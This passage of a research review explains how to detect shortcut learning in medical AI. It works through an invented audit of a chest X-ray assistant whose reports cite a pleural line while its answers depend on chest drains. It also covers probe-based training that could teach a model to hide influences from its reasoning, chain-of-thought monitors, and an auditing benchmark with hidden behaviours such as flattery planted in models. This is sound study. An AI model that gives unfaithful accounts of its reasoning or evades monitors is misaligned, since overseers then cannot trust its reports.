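If a developer rewards a model's reasoning for agreeing with a probe, the probe is no longer an independent check, and agreement between the two is no longer good evidence that either is right. The probes in this work were correct on 83% to 91% of new examples, depending on the task and model. If a probe misses a real influence, the reward teaches the model to leave that influence out of its reasoning. A developer who trained a radiology model this way would need another test that was never used in training, such as removing drains from films.

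### How far to trust learned features

A feature can track a surface pattern that accompanies the concept it is named after. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. They inserted a few words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. They then had a language model write counterexamples for 248 features that the inserted words had not activated. The model wrote ordinary text that activated each feature and paraphrased reasoning that didn't, so none met their definition of a reasoning feature.

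The sparsity penalty may encourage this. Suppose an internal state contains a cue with strength 1 in a single direction, and a varied pattern with the same total strength spread evenly over 100 directions, giving each a strength of 0.1. If the directions are perpendicular and the penalty λ is 0.4, the best sparse description reduces every strength by 0.2 and sets anything smaller to zero, so it keeps the cue at 0.8 and drops the whole pattern. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an idealised autoencoder.

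This could make the method better at finding some shortcuts than at confirming legitimate evidence. A drain or a burned-in letter looks much the same on every film, so a single feature may capture it well. The appearance of a collapsed lung varies more, and a feature labelled "pneumothorax" may respond to something that accompanies the condition instead. The method could also miss shortcuts spread over the whole image, such as a scanner's noise. Ma and colleagues tested only text models and single features, and point out that a group of features might still represent reasoning.

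The name of a feature is also an explanation, and it can be plausible without being faithful. Claude described one of Goodfire's features as a chest drain crossing the side of the chest. Anyone who looked at the films that activate the feature might agree, but if nearly all of those films also showed collapsed lungs, the feature could be responding to the lung. Only an experiment can distinguish these possibilities. The name is probably right if removing the drain from a film deactivates the feature and adding one to a film of a healthy chest activates it. An ablation is then needed to test whether the diagnosis depends on the feature.

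All these methods require access to the model's internals, except simple comparisons of inputs and outputs. Fel and colleagues could examine RAD-DINO's internals because its weights are public. Outside researchers can't do the same with the commercial models that kept reporting lesions after they were erased or sent patients from poorer ZIP codes to the emergency room more often. The companies could run probes and ablations on their own models and publish the results, but outsiders couldn't repeat them. Findings from an open model can suggest which cues to test in a closed one, though the two may have learned different shortcuts. A hospital that can only send films to a closed model and read its reports has to rely on editing the films.

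## Comparing and combining the tests on one case

A hospital can rarely run every test, and each test has different weaknesses. The table lists internal tools in three rows because a probe, an ablation and a search through learned features provide different information.

| Method | Question | Access needed | Must someone suspect the shortcut first? | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
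| Data audit | Does a cue predict the label? | Training data | No, but someone must have recorded it | A cue the model doesn't use | An unrecorded cue, or several weak cues that work together |
| Evidence test | Does the answer need the cited evidence? | Queries only | No | Signs of disease remain after the edit, so the answer rightly stays the same | The answer changes because of the editing, so the model seems to use the evidence |
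| Cue test | Does the answer change with the cue? | Queries only | Yes | The edit also alters the lung | The evidence alone is enough to keep the answer |
| Probe | Does the model encode the cue? | Weights | Yes | A cue the model encodes but doesn't use | A cue that no single direction captures |
| Ablation | Does the answer depend on that direction? | Weights | Yes | The direction also carries signs of disease | The model stores the cue in a second direction |
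| Learned features | Which cues might the model be using? | Weights | No | A feature named after a drain that responds to the lung | A cue spread over the whole image |

### An invented audit

This case and its numbers are invented. A hospital is considering a vision-language model that checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax and gives a reason for each answer. When the answer is positive, the stated reason is nearly always a pleural line. The developer has shared the training labels and the weights, so the hospital's auditors can use every method. The model runs without random sampling, so the same X-ray always gets the same answer.

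The auditors start with the 10,000 training films:

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | 1,500 | 400 |
| No drain | 500 | 7,600 |

A rule based only on whether a drain is visible would catch 75% of the pneumothoraces and clear 95% of the other films, for an AUC of 0.85. Knowing whether a drain is present removes 0.31 of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the label. A small network can also recognise drains among patients with the same diagnosis (AUC 0.97). The shortcut is therefore available and easy to detect, but the auditors do not yet know whether the assistant uses it.

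With real data, this step depends on accurate drain labels. In the NIH test set that Pedersen and colleagues used, 63% of the films with a pneumothorax and 46% of those without are labelled "drain". By those labels, the drain-only rule would have an AUC of 0.59. But people labelled the films with a pneumothorax and a network labelled those without, so the small difference may reflect the labelling.

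Next, the auditors run the assistant on 100 new films from each of four groups:

| Group | Films on which it reports a pneumothorax |
|---|---|
| Pneumothorax and drain | 96 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 55 |
| Drain, no pneumothorax | 58 |
| Neither | 4 |

The assistant would be right 92% of the time if the groups were as common as in the training data, but it misses 45 of the 100 untreated pneumothoraces. The auditors can't tell from this why it misses them, since untreated pneumothoraces may be smaller and harder to see.

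Real comparisons of this kind have the same ambiguity. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues tested a pneumothorax classifier on positive films with or without drains. The negative films in both tests had no drains. On films from the collection used for training, the AUC was 0.85 when the positive films had drains and 0.77 when they didn't. On NIH films, it was 0.81 and 0.66.

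To separate the drain from the difficulty of the case, the auditors edit the 100 films that show both. They remove the drain, erase the pneumothorax (filling in the lung markings as well as removing the pleural line), or do both. A radiologist approves every edit, though in a real audit many would fail. The table gives the number of films on which the assistant still reports a pneumothorax:

| | Pneumothorax visible | Pneumothorax erased |
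|---|---|---|
| Drain visible | 96 | 60 |
| Drain removed | 70 | 5 |

Control edits of the same size elsewhere on the film leave 95 diagnoses, so editing by itself has little effect.

Erasing the pneumothorax eliminates 36 diagnoses, so the assistant does use the lung, but 60 remain, so it often doesn't need to. Removing the drain eliminates 26 diagnoses when the collapsed lung is visible and 55 after the pneumothorax has been erased. Either cue is often enough for a diagnosis on its own, so an auditor who only removed drains would have underestimated the shortcut. Almost no diagnoses remain when both cues are gone, so a third strong cue is unlikely on these films.

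The edits also help explain the earlier gap between 96 treated and 55 untreated cases. Removing the drain accounts for 26 of those 41 points, and the other 15 probably reflect harder cases.

The auditors then read the reports. Of the 96 original diagnoses, 93 cite a pleural line and four give the drain as a reason. Only one of the 26 diagnoses that disappear when the drain is removed had cited it, so the model uses the shortcut mostly without stating it. Of the 60 diagnoses that survive the erasure, 51 still cite a pleural line, although the film no longer has one.

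The drain changes the assistant's answers, so the assistant must encode it. The auditors therefore train a probe only to find a direction to ablate. They compare films with the same diagnosis, and the probe detects drains with an AUC of 0.98. Ablating the probe's direction reduces the number of diagnoses on the 100 original films from 96 to 73, while ablating random directions leaves the number at 95 or 96. On the films with a drain but no pneumothorax, ablating the probe's direction reduces false reports from 58 to 14.

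The ablation might also have damaged the assistant's ability to recognise a collapsed lung. The auditors check this on the untreated cases, which have no drain, and the number of diagnoses barely changes, from 55 to 54. Image editing and ablation tend to fail for different reasons, so their similar results (70 and 73) are better evidence together than either is alone.

The auditors can conclude that the assistant uses both the lung and the drain but usually cites only the lung. In an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains, the assistant could miss nearly half of the pneumothoraces.

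### Reading the pattern of results

Other models would give other combinations of results:

| Pattern | What the tests find | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Available but unused | The cue predicts the label, but adding or removing it doesn't change answers | No sign of reliance in this model, though another trained on the same data may differ |
| Encoded but unused | A probe detects the cue, but neither edits nor ablation change answers | The information is there, and a new task built on the same model could still use it |
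| Used and stated | The cue changes answers and the reports cite it | A reader can discount the answer, but the model will still fail where the cue misleads |
| Used and unstated | The cue changes answers and the reports cite only legitimate features | Reading the reports won't reveal the failures |
| Evidence and shortcut both used | Each changes answers, especially when the other is absent | The reports are partly right, and the model is least reliable where cue and disease come apart |

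The first pattern occurs in real models. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applied a data audit and a cue test to the same ten text patterns in MultiNLI. A language model proposed the patterns as short programs, and the researchers ran these on the dataset to find the ones associated with a label. Another language model then edited each pattern out without changing the right answer, and the researchers measured whether the classifier's confidence in the associated label fell. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa only six, although both had trained on the same data.

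Neither model met the test's criterion for using a pattern with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though the odds of its associated label were ten times as high when the pattern was present. The strength of a correlation in the data is therefore a poor guide to whether a model uses it. However, the cue test's edits often removed several patterns at once, which can exaggerate the effect of each.

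A model that uses both a shortcut and the legitimate feature can look as if it had learned only the shortcut. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network on X-rays in which 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, as did 25% of those without. Its AUC was 0.995 on a test set where every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did. When they reversed this pairing, the AUC fell to 0.23, which means the network usually scored patients with only a drain above patients with only a pneumothorax.

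They then adjusted the scores separately for films with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. Suppose that 75% of the films with drains and 25% of those without show a pneumothorax. Adjusting both groups to 50% divides the odds by three for a film with a drain and multiplies them by three for a film without one. A score of 0.60 with a drain becomes 0.33, and a score of 0.30 without one becomes 0.56.

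After the adjustment, the AUC was 0.73 on both test sets. The adjustment doesn't reorder films within either group, so the improvement must come from evidence of disease that was already in the scores. The network had learned to recognise the disease but gave the drain more weight. To use this adjustment, a clinic would need to know whether each new film shows a drain.

### Varying what the model encodes

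Brown and colleagues join two kinds of evidence most directly. Their method, ShorT (short for shortcut testing), varies how strongly a model encodes an attribute and checks whether its behaviour changes too. In their main experiment, the diagnosis was pleural effusion, the attribute was the patient's age, and the behaviour was how much the model's error rates varied with age. The method works as follows:

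1. Add a second output to the diagnostic network, so that the same internal state has to serve for predicting both the disease and the patient's age.
2. During training, multiply the age output's corrections to the shared layers by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the network encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes it discard age.
3. Train 125 models, using 25 factors and five random starts for each.
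4. Freeze each model and train a simple predictor to read age from its internal state. A larger error in years means that the model encodes age less.
5. Measure how much each model's true and false positive rates change with age.
6. Calculate the rank correlation between the results of steps 4 and 5, leaving out models with an AUC below 0.8.

A negative correlation means that models that encode age less are also fairer. Brown and colleagues checked the method by dropping some patients from the training data to strengthen or remove the link between age and effusion. They also applied it to acne in a skin-disease model:

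| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.02 |
| Effusion, link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, link removed | About zero | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.07 |

The effusion results are what a working test should give, and they also show why a probe alone isn't enough. Among models that encoded age about equally well, with age readable to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on the strengthened link.

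For acne, the age difference was largest, the model encoded age strongly, and it was much less sensitive in older patients. An auditor with only a data audit, a probe and the error rates would probably have blamed a shortcut. Varying how strongly the model encoded age had no clear effect on fairness, so Brown and colleagues looked to other causes, such as acne that looks different in older patients. But a *p*-value of 0.07 doesn't rule out a weaker shortcut.

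ShorT detects whether shortcut learning is present, not how strong it is. It also requires retraining, so a hospital can't apply it to a finished product. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) argues that such methods provide too little information for reducing the shortcut. This criticism only partly applies to ShorT, because when Brown and colleagues used it to test whether race affected the detection of enlarged hearts, some of the models they trained were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

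The developer of the invented assistant could do the same with chest drains by training versions that encode drains to different degrees and comparing how many untreated pneumothoraces each version misses.

### Several detectors on the same planted cue

Cajas and colleagues ran 12 detectors on artificial internal states in which they had planted a difference between two groups of patients. These are the detection rates for some of them, by the size of the planted difference:

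| Detector | None | Small (0.2) | Medium (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Statistical test of each internal number | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Geometric analysis | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Bias direction, sufficient input subsets and demographic parity (each) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| At least 7 of the 12 agree | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Three detectors gave a positive result every time, even when there was nothing to find. The geometric analysis looks best here, but it also gave a positive result every time once the internal states contained 256 or more numbers, even with nothing to find. Requiring seven detectors to agree eliminated the false positives but missed the small difference.

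The ranking also changed on real data. The statistical and geometric detectors flagged none of the attributes (sex, age and race) in two collections of chest X-rays. Probes detected sex in most of the networks but never detected race, which several other methods flagged. Even if every method had flagged an attribute, that would have shown only that the networks encoded it, not that they used it to make predictions.

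Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, compared an automatic search with a behavioural test. They trained five sound classifiers, each on recordings in which the target sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. Four classifiers did significantly worse on recordings without the accompanying sound, but the fifth, which could have used a ticking clock to recognise dogs, did not.

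The search located the moments in a recording that most affected the classifier's output. Six audio models then described those moments, and the search kept descriptions on which at least three models agreed. Without a list of sounds to look for, it identified three of the four learned shortcuts, described the fourth (wind) only as a "continuous sound", and did not wrongly report the clock as a shortcut. The sample was small, with only five classifiers. The test also used different recordings with and without the extra sound, so some may have been harder to classify for other reasons.

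*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared how well monitors that read a small language model's text and probes of its internal state could detect when the model had relied on a hint. The researchers determined reliance by running each question with and without the hint. Probes were the most consistent. Monitors that read the reasoning could match them in mathematics, where the written steps often failed to lead to the hinted answer. They did less well on general questions, where many lines of reasoning can support the same answer. A radiology report is more like the general questions than the mathematics.

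Access to the weights doesn't guarantee a better audit. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI investigator searched for hidden behaviours, such as flattery, planted in language models. It succeeded in 58% of runs with its best query-only tool and 35.5% with ordinary chat alone. Sparse autoencoders, which require access to the weights, gave little benefit.

### When tests disagree

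Many apparent disagreements between tests arise because the tests measure different things. For example, a probe may detect drains while a cue test finds no effect, and both results can be correct. Treating each result as a vote and counting the votes would hide this. Cajas and colleagues' results show another problem with counting votes, which is that a detector that always raises the alarm adds one to every count.

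Two tests truly conflict when they address the same question but give different results. Suppose that removing drains from the films changes many diagnoses, but ablating the drain direction changes none. Editing the films may have also made the lungs look healthier, or the assistant may store information about the drain in more than one direction. To check the first possibility, the auditors can have a radiologist compare the lungs before and after the edit. To check the second, they can train a new probe on the ablated states. If the probe can still detect drains, the ablation was incomplete, and its null result is only weak evidence that the diagnoses don't depend on drains.

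If the model still diagnoses pneumothorax after the pneumothorax is erased, but no suspected cue has any effect, either signs of disease remain or the auditors haven't thought of the right cue. Once a radiologist has ruled out remaining signs of disease, the auditors can search the model's learned features or look for groups of films with unusually many errors. If the audit finds a strong cue but removing it changes nothing, the auditors should also add it to healthy films and include cases where the disease is hard to see.

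Unedited films can sometimes rule out an editing artifact. Some patients have one film from just before a doctor inserted a drain and another from soon after. The lung may have re-expanded in between, so a radiologist would have to select pairs in which the collapse looks about the same. If the assistant reports a pneumothorax much more often on the second film of these pairs, editing can't explain the difference.
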